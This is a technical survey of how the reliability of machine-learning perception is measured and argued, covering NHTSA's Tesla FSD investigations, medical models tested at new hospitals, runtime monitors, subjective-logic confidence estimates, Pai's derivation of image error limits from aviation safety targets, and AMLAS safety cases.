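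In October 2024 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

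Tesla has since updated the detection system and, according to its own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also has concerns about the updated version. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to a second stage, an engineering analysis that covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, October 2026) described that analysis as still under way.

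Tests before release could probably have exposed the weakness. Glare, fog and dust are ordinary driving conditions, and a controlled test can measure how far away a camera system detects a stationary car in each. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks for the maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the removal of radar. The public documents don't show whether Tesla ran such tests or what the results were.

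### Medical models at new hospitals

Medical studies provide better measurements, because researchers can run a finished model on another hospital's records and compare its output with the diagnoses. They usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

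In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from an outside hospital. About a third of the X-rays from one of the training hospitals showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other, and networks could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data. Recognising the hospital could therefore raise a network's score on the ordinary held-out test, and testing at one outside hospital was enough to expose the problem.

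The second case is a model already in wide use that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the hospital software supplier that sold it, had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Part of the gap in AUROC may come from different definitions of sepsis. The test used existing records, so a hospital could have run it before switching the alerts on.

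### What field records leave out

The hospital studies had a diagnosis for every patient, including those the model missed, but road records have nothing comparable. If a car's software loses track of the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and the driver brakes in time on 999 of them, the crash record contains one event. The other 999 were also failures, and they would be far more useful for estimating the software's failure probability.

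The mileage driven in poor visibility with FSD on is also uncertain. Nine crashes would be one per million miles if the cars drove 9 million such miles, and one per 100 million if they drove 900 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for fog or glare.

The count of crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 about seven months afterwards. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of delayed crash reports, some of which had arrived in a single batch. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection,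 which it said it had fixed.

Outsiders have even less evidence. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal records so heavily redacted that it is unclear what the public can learn from them. Sometimes nobody yet knows whether the system was on. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked police car at a closed-off crash scene in California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this.

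A crash record may not identify the component that failed. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software breaking traffic rules, which it said happened most often at intersections. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured. In six of the crash reports, the car entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. The classifier could have mistaken the colour of the light, or the planning software could have had the right colour and driven on anyway. Some owners complained that FSD did not recognise traffic lights correctly, but drivers can't observe the classifier's output reliably enough to tell which component failed.

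Finally, the software changes while the records accumulate. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the updated detection system or which cars had it, and in its letter it asked for the software version running in each crash. If a new version contains a retrained network, the zero-failure rule requires a new set of trials, unless someone can show that the old ones still apply.

### How runtime monitors work

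Tesla's degradation detection system is a runtime monitor, a separate check that flags untrustworthy inputs or outputs. Most monitors for classifiers calculate an anomaly score for each input and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad inputs but causes more false alarms.

A monitor can compute its anomaly score from the classifier's outputs, hidden values or inputs. An output monitor might use 1 minus the classifier's highest class score, so an answer with a score of 0.6 gets an anomaly score of 0.4. A hidden-value monitor records the range of those values during training and flags any image that produces values outside it. An input monitor might train a second network to reconstruct familiar images and flag any image it reconstructs badly.

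In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to compare monitors, which they call supervisors, on equal terms. They proposed seven measures and six pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested two monitors.

The first used the highest class score of a CIFAR-10 network with 91.9% accuracy. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, and made up half of the test. The monitor's AUROC was 0.857, which sounds respectable. But with the threshold set to reject 5% of the familiar images, it caught only 28% of the unfamiliar ones. To bring the accuracy on accepted images back to 91.9%, it had to reject 77% of all the images. A perfect monitor would have rejected about half. (Some of the classes overlap, so a few of the "unfamiliar" images were not very unfamiliar.)

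The second monitor, a variational autoencoder trained on simulated images of a sunny highway, perfectly separated such images from images with artificial fog and images of city streets. But the test included no classifier, so it can't show whether rejecting the foggy images would have prevented any mistakes.

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger comparison with 79 data sets, covering new classes, noise, severe sensor faults, changes such as snow and rotation, and adversarial examples. The researchers tested one monitor of each kind on a small network and scored them from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (chance) to 1 (always right). They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than random ones.

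When the classifier had learned German traffic signs and the unfamiliar images were Belgian signs, the three monitors scored 0.01, 0.23 and 0.03. The third monitor flagged every Belgian sign, but also 99% of the German ones. Results varied widely between conditions. The input monitor scored 0.81 for German signs in heavy snow and −0.28 for the same signs in heavy fog. Its false alarm rate on unaltered signs was 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test. Using different unfamiliar images should not change that rate, so the monitor's settings probably differed between the two tests.

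### An unfamiliar input is not a wrong answer

Ferreira and colleagues scored each monitor on two tasks: detecting unfamiliar images and stopping wrong answers. A monitor can do the first well and the second badly. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 images, with the following results.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar images | 882 | 18 |
| 100 unfamiliar images | 70 | 30 |

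A monitor that perfectly detects unfamiliar images rejects 100 images. This stops 30 of the 48 mistakes but also discards 70 correct answers. The other 18 mistakes are on familiar images, so better detection of unfamiliar images would not catch them.

In the 2021 benchmark, discarding every answer that a monitor flagged also removed many correct answers. On familiar German signs, the score fell from 0.96 for the classifier alone to between 0.50 and 0.64, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The two tasks coincide only for new classes. For example, if a classifier has no class for electric scooters, every answer it gives about one is wrong.

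A correct alarm helps only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a warning one second before a collision leaves the driver 30 metres in which to react. In its letter, NHTSA therefore asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks why a 2024 update changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

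A monitor that learns from data needs the same kinds of evidence as the classifier it checks. The letter asks how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test its monitor, how many correct and incorrect alarms the monitor gave, and what alarm threshold it used. It also asks whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking made the system miss more real hazards.

### Correcting the estimate instead of raising an alarm

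More recent work uses the monitor to adjust the system's behaviour. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) studied simulated cars that follow another vehicle at a safe distance. One network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and another estimates the car's position in the lane. Both become less accurate in rain and fog.

The researchers collected pairs of estimates and true positions in simulation, and trained a third network to predict the range of true positions that could correspond to a given estimate. While the car is driving, a second step picks the most dangerous position in that range and passes it to the controller. If the camera estimate is 40 metres and the true distance could be anything from 28 to 45 metres, the controller brakes as if the distance were 28 metres. If every position in the range is safe, no correction is necessary.

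The correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%) of 45 simulated runs that had been unsafe without it. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average, so the car did not stay safe simply by driving very slowly. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where the true position lay outside the predicted range. That range comes from data about conditions that experts chose in advance, so the method can fail in new conditions, just as a classifier can.

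### Counting evidence with subjective logic

Field evidence accumulates slowly, and an assessor needs a way to combine it with earlier tests without treating ten observations like ten thousand. Subjective logic does this by dividing an opinion about a claim into three parts that add up to 1. With r successes and s failures,

belief = r / (r + s + 2),

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2),

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

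The 2 is the "prior weight", which determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. When assessors want a single expected probability of success, they usually add half the uncertainty to the belief, which gives (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 successes | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
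| 4 successes, 4 failures | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 98 successes, 2 failures | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, so it is the same for eight successes as for four successes and four failures. It is also not an upper limit on the failure probability. After 15,000 successes and no failures, it is about 0.00013, below the 95% confidence upper limit of 0.0002 from the same trials.

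These formulas express ordinary Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely and updates that assessment with each observation. Like the earlier formulas, they assume that observations are independent and that the failure probability is constant.

### CUBICS: a separate opinion for each situation

A camera that works by day and night, in sun and fog, is unlikely to have a constant failure probability. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keep a separate opinion for each. They intend the evidence to come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real vehicle without controlling it. A further opinion covers how often each situation occurs. They combine this with the opinions for each situation to get an overall opinion, much like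 the earlier weighted sum but with the uncertainty carried through.

The vehicle's situation may be uncertain. If the vehicle assigns an 80% probability to fog and 20% to clear weather when the classifier fails, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 observations across eight situations with known failure rates, and the opinions converged on the correct values. This test mainly checks the arithmetic, since the simulation followed the method's assumptions. They then tested a recent object detector on 10,000 labelled road images from Berkeley Deep Drive. The table shows the detector's results for people.

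| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure of 65.3% gives no hint that the detector found only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. That sample is small, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the 22 detections were independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, still well below 65%. (Several of the people may have been in the same picture, which would widen the range.)

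Combining the separate opinions gave the same overall share as pooling all the counts, 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from the situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. The frequencies came from the test images, not from actual use.

Mistakes about the situation can do more damage than the paper suggests. Herd and colleagues imitated such mistakes by moving some of the clear-day results into other situations. They conclude that this mostly blurs the differences between situations and does not create false confidence. By their own formulas, however, it can create false confidence where data are scarce. Moving 1% of the clear-day results into the foggy group adds about 28 people found and 15 missed. The expected share found in fog rises from 25% to 51% and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030,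 so the assessor would be more confident in a much worse estimate.

The method treats a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same as one far away, and it gives old observations the same weight as new ones even if the detector's performance has changed. The experiment also had correct labels for every image. Shadow mode would supply many more images and a better record of exposure, but a person or another system would still have to determine which people the detector missed.

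### Lowering confidence quickly after a failure

When a classifier has a long record of successes, a few new failures hardly change the totals. This is appropriate for estimating a constant failure rate, but the totals respond too slowly if the failures mean that conditions have changed. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) propose a faster-reacting rule for updating the opinion attached to a single claim in a safety case.

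Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers then raised the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data's quality. In a driving simulator, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

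The update first adds the new successes and violations to the old counts in the usual way. It then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest ten frames, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

Suppose the claim starts with 90 successes and no failures, which gives a belief of 0.98. The next ten frames contain three violations, so their disbelief is 3/12 = 0.25. Adding the counts lowers the belief only to 97/102 = 0.95. If the second step then moves a quarter of the belief to disbelief, the belief falls to 0.71. This has the same effect as counting about 24 past successes as failures. The result is useful as a warning level, but it no longer estimates how often the detector works. Herd and Heinemann say that they depart from Bayesian updating.

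In the simulations, belief dropped when violations occurred and then recovered slowly. During a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short drive at night left considerable uncertainty because it provided few frames.

In the example above, however, the belief would take only about 490 frames without a violation to return to 0.95, which is 16 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. The method treats successive groups of ten frames as independent, which video frames are not, and Herd and Heinemann plan to relax this assumption.

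The monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a success. Driving along an empty road would therefore increase confidence in the cone detector, even though it had nothing to detect. Leaving such frames out would fix this. A harder problem is that the simulator supplies the true position of every cone, whereas a real car would need another source, such as a second sensor or people labelling a sample of the images.

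Herd and Heinemann suggest that fleet operators act when disbelief in the updated opinion passes a threshold, for example by adding human supervision or no longer using the function in certain conditions. Operators could avoid overreacting to brief drops by waiting until a drop has lasted for a set number of observations, but a longer wait means more driving with a detector that may be failing.

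## Deriving a classifier's error limit from a system safety target

An operator needs a threshold for deciding when a detector's record is bad enough to withdraw it, and testers need a limit to test the failure probability against. The limit of 0.0002 used in several earlier examples comes from aviation, where engineers start from the harm a failure could do, set a limit on how often the whole system may fail, and divide that limit among its parts. Ganesh Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends this calculation to a limit on how often a neural network may miss a sign in a single image.

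### From a missed warning to 2 in 10,000

The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area marked with a "no entry" sign, such as a one-way taxiway or a road. A neural network looks for a sign in each picture from a forward-facing camera, and ordinary software decides from 12 successive results whether a sign is there. Pai took the system and its safety targets from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The original design can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the warning.

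Pilots still have to look for the signs themselves, so the warning is a backup in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a failure of the warning as "minor", the category for failures that slightly reduce safety margins or slightly increase workload. US guidance allows a minor failure up to once in 1,000 flight hours. A more serious rating would lower the limit.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Here a faulty alert can come from the cockpit warning system, the braking controller, other hardware or the sign detector. Dmitriev and colleagues allow the detector 4 missed warnings in 10,000 flights, a tenth of the 40 alert failures that the hourly limit would permit over 10,000 four-hour flights. They then halve the detector's limit to 2 in 10,000 because an average flight passes two signs. Pai states this limit per taxi operation,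 which is consistent with passing one sign before take-off and one after landing.

Aviation engineers normally assign probabilities only to hardware failures. Pai assigns them to the network's mistakes too, because even a fixed program has a failure probability when its inputs vary. Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing while all the equipment works normally, which is how a classifier usually fails.

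Some calculations give credit for errors that do no harm. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which concerns automated cars, researchers multiplied the share of driving in each of three speed ranges by the chance of a dangerous situation there:

0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.199.

Only about a fifth of severe perception errors could then cause a failure of the whole vehicle, so the permitted error rate is five times the vehicle's permitted failure rate. This calculation assumes that misses are equally likely at all speeds, which the researchers concede may not be quite true. A similar adjustment for alert pilots would be a mistake in the aircraft example, because the "minor" rating already accounts for them.

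### Six detections out of twelve

The aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 metres per second (30 knots), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. At top speed, the aircraft therefore travels 46 metres before braking starts and another 20 before it stops. The detector works from a distance of 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. Twelve images in that time is a rate of about ten per second.

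The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability p, and the misses are independent, then

Pr(missed sign) = Σ C(12, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed over k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5 = 0.000047. Eight misses add 0.000003 and the remaining terms almost nothing, so the total is about 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000. This is a quarter of the limit. The total reaches 0.0002 when p is about 12.4%.

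Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image in testing and sets 12.4% as the upper limit on the true rate. Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead and arrived at a 19% miss rate with five detections needed. The binomial formula gives 4 missed signs in 10,000 for that combination, twice the limit.

A 10% miss rate, which seems very high for an aircraft, is acceptable here only because seven independent misses in 12 images are very unlikely. Even if the safety target were ten times stricter, at 2 in 100,000, the permitted miss rate per image would fall only from 12.4% to 8.7%.

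Pai also sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for each group of 12 images, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. This allows at most two misses per group. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 10% would exceed the ratio in 11% of groups, even if its misses were independent, so the ratio makes more sense as a warning level than as a pass mark.

### A test set of 26,393 images

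A detector that misses 10% of the test images may have a somewhat higher true miss rate. The gap between 10% and the 12.4% limit is 2.4 percentage points. Pai uses half of it as the tolerance, 0.012, and keeps the other half as a safety margin. With a 0.1% risk of a misleading result, Hoeffding's inequality gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images.

If the detector misses no more than 10% of these, its true miss rate is almost certainly below 11.2%. At that rate, the binomial formula gives about one missed sign in 10,000.

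Pai chose the 0.1% to match the order of magnitude of the safety target. But the 0.1% is the chance that a test misleads the engineers, rather than the chance that an aircraft misses a sign, so it does not follow from the target. Pai also notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic and that other methods could need fewer images. For example, the normal approximation to the binomial gives about 6,800.

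Either way, the images must be independent, so 26,393 of them could require nearly as many separate approaches.

### When the images fail together

The light, the lens and the sign hardly change in 1.2 seconds, so whatever made the network miss the first image will often still be there for the other eleven. If the network always misses either all 12 images or none, the confirmation rule gives no protection, and a 10% miss rate per image becomes a 10% miss rate per sign, which is 500 times the target.

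The loss rate can be higher still, because seven misses are enough to lose a sign and the other five add nothing. If misses always came in groups of exactly seven per approach, the system would lose 12 × 0.1 / 7 = 17% of signs at the same 10% miss rate. Under any pattern of dependence, the share of signs lost is at most 12p/7. To meet the target without any assumption about dependence, the network could therefore miss at most 0.012% of images, a limit about a thousand times stricter than 12.4%.

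Real detectors fall somewhere in between. *CoDANN II*, by EASA and the company Daedalean, distinguishes two kinds of error. Some are isolated, and changing a single pixel might correct them, so the next image is no more likely to fail than any other. Others occur where the task is harder or the training data were sparse, and these come in runs. EASA recommends measuring the average error in separate parts of the operating range, because the overall average can be low even when the error in one part is high. For example, the network in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) estimates an aircraft's position and heading on the runway. Its average squared error was 15.7 at night but between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud.

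A weakness in a small part of the range is enough to violate the target. Suppose low sun affects 1% of approaches, and the sign detector misses half of the images in those approaches and 9.6% in the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 10%. But it misses seven or more of the 12 images in 39% of low-sun approaches, which raises the overall chance of a missed sign to 0.0039, nearly 20 times the limit. The correlation between misses on two images from the same approach is only about 0.02, so engineers could easily overlook it. A large test of independent single images would measure a miss rate of about 10%, right at the requirement, and would not reveal the problem.

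### What the requirement leaves to be shown

Pai concedes that successive images are correlated, so the binomial model's independence condition is not met, but says the model is used only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify, on realistic, correlated image sequences, that the detector meets all the requirements, including the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

This is a good answer for verification. But Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction. The argument is that random mistakes lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so a detector that meets limits derived from random mistakes will also meet the target. The low-sun example contradicts this for the limits on single images, since that detector has an acceptable miss rate per image but still misses far too many signs.

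A detector can also exceed the 12.4% limit and never miss a sign. If it always missed the first five images of a sign, when the sign is furthest away, and always recognised the last seven, its miss rate would be 42% per image. Meeting the limit is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. The limit is a reasonable goal for the engineers who train the network, but the safety claim needs evidence about whole approaches to a sign.

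By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that the limit holds takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. The flights would have to include different airports, weather and times of day in realistic proportions. Even a detector that matched Pai's model exactly, with independent misses at a rate of 10%, would have a 53% chance of missing at least one sign in such a test.

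*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) suggests a way to tighten the calculation, using errors in estimating distance while a car brakes. It recommends that engineers assume neighbouring errors occur together, and show that the car is safe even then, unless they have strong arguments against that assumption. It is right to make engineers justify a more lenient assumption, though for the sign detector this approach would make the permitted miss rate very low.

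*The missing link* (2021) proposes a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors using the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. For example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming car can produce a wrong estimate of its speed, which can lead to a dangerous left turn. The expression can differ between operating conditions. Pai's binomial formula is a linking expression that stays the same in all conditions.

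A separate calculation for each situation, as in Herd and colleagues' method, would reveal the 39% miss rate in low sun. It would still underestimate the risk if misses in low sun also tended to occur together, for example because the glare is worse on some approaches than on others.

### Sharing the error budget with robustness

Pai's calculation leaves out failures caused by blur, noise and other perturbations, but the paper proposes a place for them. In Pai's view, a network that is fragile under perturbation reflects a poorly defined operational design domain. If blurred images occur at airports, they belong in the domain and in the operational profile, and the network's mistakes on them count like any others. Aviation engineers already treat a lack of robustness in ordinary software as a gap in its requirements. The limit per image would then cover two parts:

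misses caused by perturbations + all other misses ≤ 12.4% of images.

Pai leaves the size of each part to future work. Suppose, for example, that the lens is dirty in 5% of taxi operations and that the detector misses 40% of images in those operations. This uses up 2 percentage points of the budget and leaves 10.4 for the rest, so the detector may miss up to 10.9% of images through a clean lens. Engineers could compare cleaning the lens more often with improving the network, because both would reduce the same total.

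But a dirty lens stays dirty for all 12 images. With a 40% miss rate, the detector misses the sign in 16% of approaches, even if the misses are otherwise independent. Dirty lenses alone would cause 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008 missed signs per approach, 40 times the limit, even though the average miss rate per image meets its own limit. It would be safer to divide the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 between the two causes and work out a permitted miss rate for each.

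Paul and colleagues' report, which the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored but has not adopted as policy, concerns a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after landing. They list a "robustness failure", such as a wrong answer on a slightly noisy or tilted image, as a separate failure condition. Unfamiliar inputs, which a filter should reject, are another. To reduce the risk, they require training data that include every known non-adversarial variation that can affect the output. The aircraft also has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

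The requirements set no numerical limit on the networks' errors, even though a failure could be catastrophic. Engineers can therefore check the training data without knowing how often each kind of noise occurs, but they can't tell how much this lowers the probability of an accident. Comparing the three networks' results would also miss an error that all three made.

A shared budget works best for disturbances whose frequency engineers can measure, such as dirty lenses. It is harder to apply to deliberate tampering, because an attacker can choose how often to strike. A separate requirement for tampering is therefore easier to justify.

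### False alarms and other omissions

The most important omission is false alarms. All of Pai's requirements concern scenes that contain a sign, so a detector that reported a sign in every image would meet them. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. In the fault tree, the detector's limit of 2 in 10,000 covers both missed signs and false alarms, so any allowance for false alarms would reduce the allowance for misses.

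Requiring more detections to confirm a sign reduces false confirmations but increases missed signs. The table shows the effect of requiring five, six or seven detections, assuming that errors are independent and that the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images without one.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image that meets the target | Chance of a false alarm in 12 images |
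|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3% | 0.00018 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0.000011 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 0.0000005 |

(For five and seven detections, Pai gives 17.7% and 8.7%, read from a graph. By the formula, both are slightly over the limit.)

The detector runs throughout the taxi operation, not only near signs, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Fifteen minutes at ten images a second is 9,000 images, or 750 separate groups of 12. With a false alarm rate of 0.000011 per group, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.8%, or one in 120 taxi operations. Pilots who get frequent false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Objects that resemble the sign would raise the rate, because the network could mistake them for the sign in all 12 images. Pai assumes that there are no such objects, that the camera works, and that no data are corrupted on the way to the cockpit.

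Pai suggests replacing the binomial model with a multinomial one, which allows more than two outcomes per image, and using Bayesian methods to represent uncertainty about the error rates. The method also needs extending to networks that output a number instead of a class. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, addresses that case. It proposes an "exceedance rate", the share of outputs whose error is larger than a set threshold, so that each output again counts as either a success or a failure. The thesis sets separate requirements for the whole operating range, for local parts of it and for operational tolerance. Its topics for future work include converting these requirements into a failure probability per flight hour, the unit in which the aircraft's safety target is originally stated.

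## Using the measurements in a safety case

After testing a classifier against an error limit, engineers must make a safety case to persuade a regulator that the results are relevant to the car or aircraft in use. A low error rate supports the case only if the tests resembled actual use, the labels were correct and the limit was strict enough to prevent harm, so engineers need to support each of these points separately.

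### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes a fact. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers usually start from one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols that includes shapes for assumptions and context, such as the description of the operational design domain.

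Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look for weaknesses in the context, the evidence and the inference from evidence to claim. Suppose a team claims that its detector works at night and cites an accurate report of a daytime test. The weakness is in the inference, because a daytime test doesn't show that the detector works at night. If the team does test at night but its description of the domain leaves out unlit roads, the weakness is in the context.

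### One branch for a pedestrian detector

One claim in a safety case might be that a car's detector misses pedestrians rarely enough in its stated domain, daytime city driving in clear weather or fog. In this invented example, a miss means the detector doesn't recognise a pedestrian in time for the car to brake.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car is safe enough if the detector misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians | Hazard analysis and braking calculations | Misses are no more common in the most dangerous encounters |
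| In clear weather, it misses at most 0.05% | 6,000 independent encounters without a miss | The encounters are a fair sample of clear-weather driving |
| In fog, it misses at most 1% | Robustness tests on images with simulated fog | Simulated fog is at least as hard as real fog |
| At most 5% of encounters happen in fog | Weather records | Pedestrians are no more common on foggy days |
| A monitor slows the car to a safe speed in half of foggy encounters | Tests of the monitor | The detector misses no more pedestrians in the other half |

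Without the monitor, the miss rate is at most

0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.0475% + 0.05% = 0.0975%,

which is just inside the limit. If real fog causes twice as many misses as simulated fog, the total rises to 0.1475% and the claim is false, although every measurement was correct. An error of that size is plausible. In the tests by Wei and colleagues described earlier, even mild photographed prints changed classifiers' results more than three times as often as synthetic corruptions did. The monitor would halve the contribution from fog and bring the total back to 0.0975%, but only if its own assumption holds.

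If the statistical limits for clear weather and fog each have 95% confidence, there is up to a 10% risk that at least one of them is wrong.

Burton and Herd analyse a similar case, but they start from the more basic problem that engineers can't fully define "pedestrian". They suggest requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, or restricting where the car may drive. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs have the same problem, because nobody can say exactly which inputs are unfamiliar without first defining the familiar ones. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so there are few real examples for testing the monitor.

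### The AMLAS method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building this kind of case while the component is being developed. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), applies the method's six stages to a stop sign detector.

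1. Scoping. Engineers work out what the component must do to keep the whole vehicle safe. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. Requirements. They translate these into terms that suit a learned model. The mean average precision must be at least 0.90, and must stay there across set levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.
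3. Data. They specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning. Developers train candidate models, record their decisions, and choose a model using the internal test data.
5. Verification. The team tests the chosen model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment. Engineers check that the model still meets its requirements on the vehicle's own hardware and in use.

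Each stage includes a template argument, which the team completes with its own evidence. Together, the completed templates form the component's safety case.

The work can grow quickly at the data stage. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. The data must represent every viable combination, and there could be up to 1,728 of these (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3).

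A safety case can easily go wrong at the requirements stage. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs with no false detections and never finds the other 10%. Its average precision is 0.90, which meets the technical requirement, but it misses twice as many signs as the safety requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues ask engineers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, which the engineers could not do for this detector.

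The verification stage has the strictest rules about evidence. Verification must be independent of development, so that no information about the verification data leaks into training. The data should be difficult but realistic, and whoever collects them should aim to make the model fail. For the stop-sign detector, this means adding images at the extremes of each range and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The team must also show that the test computer is representative of the one in the vehicle. Where proof is feasible, the team must justify that the proved property captures what the safety requirement was meant to achieve.

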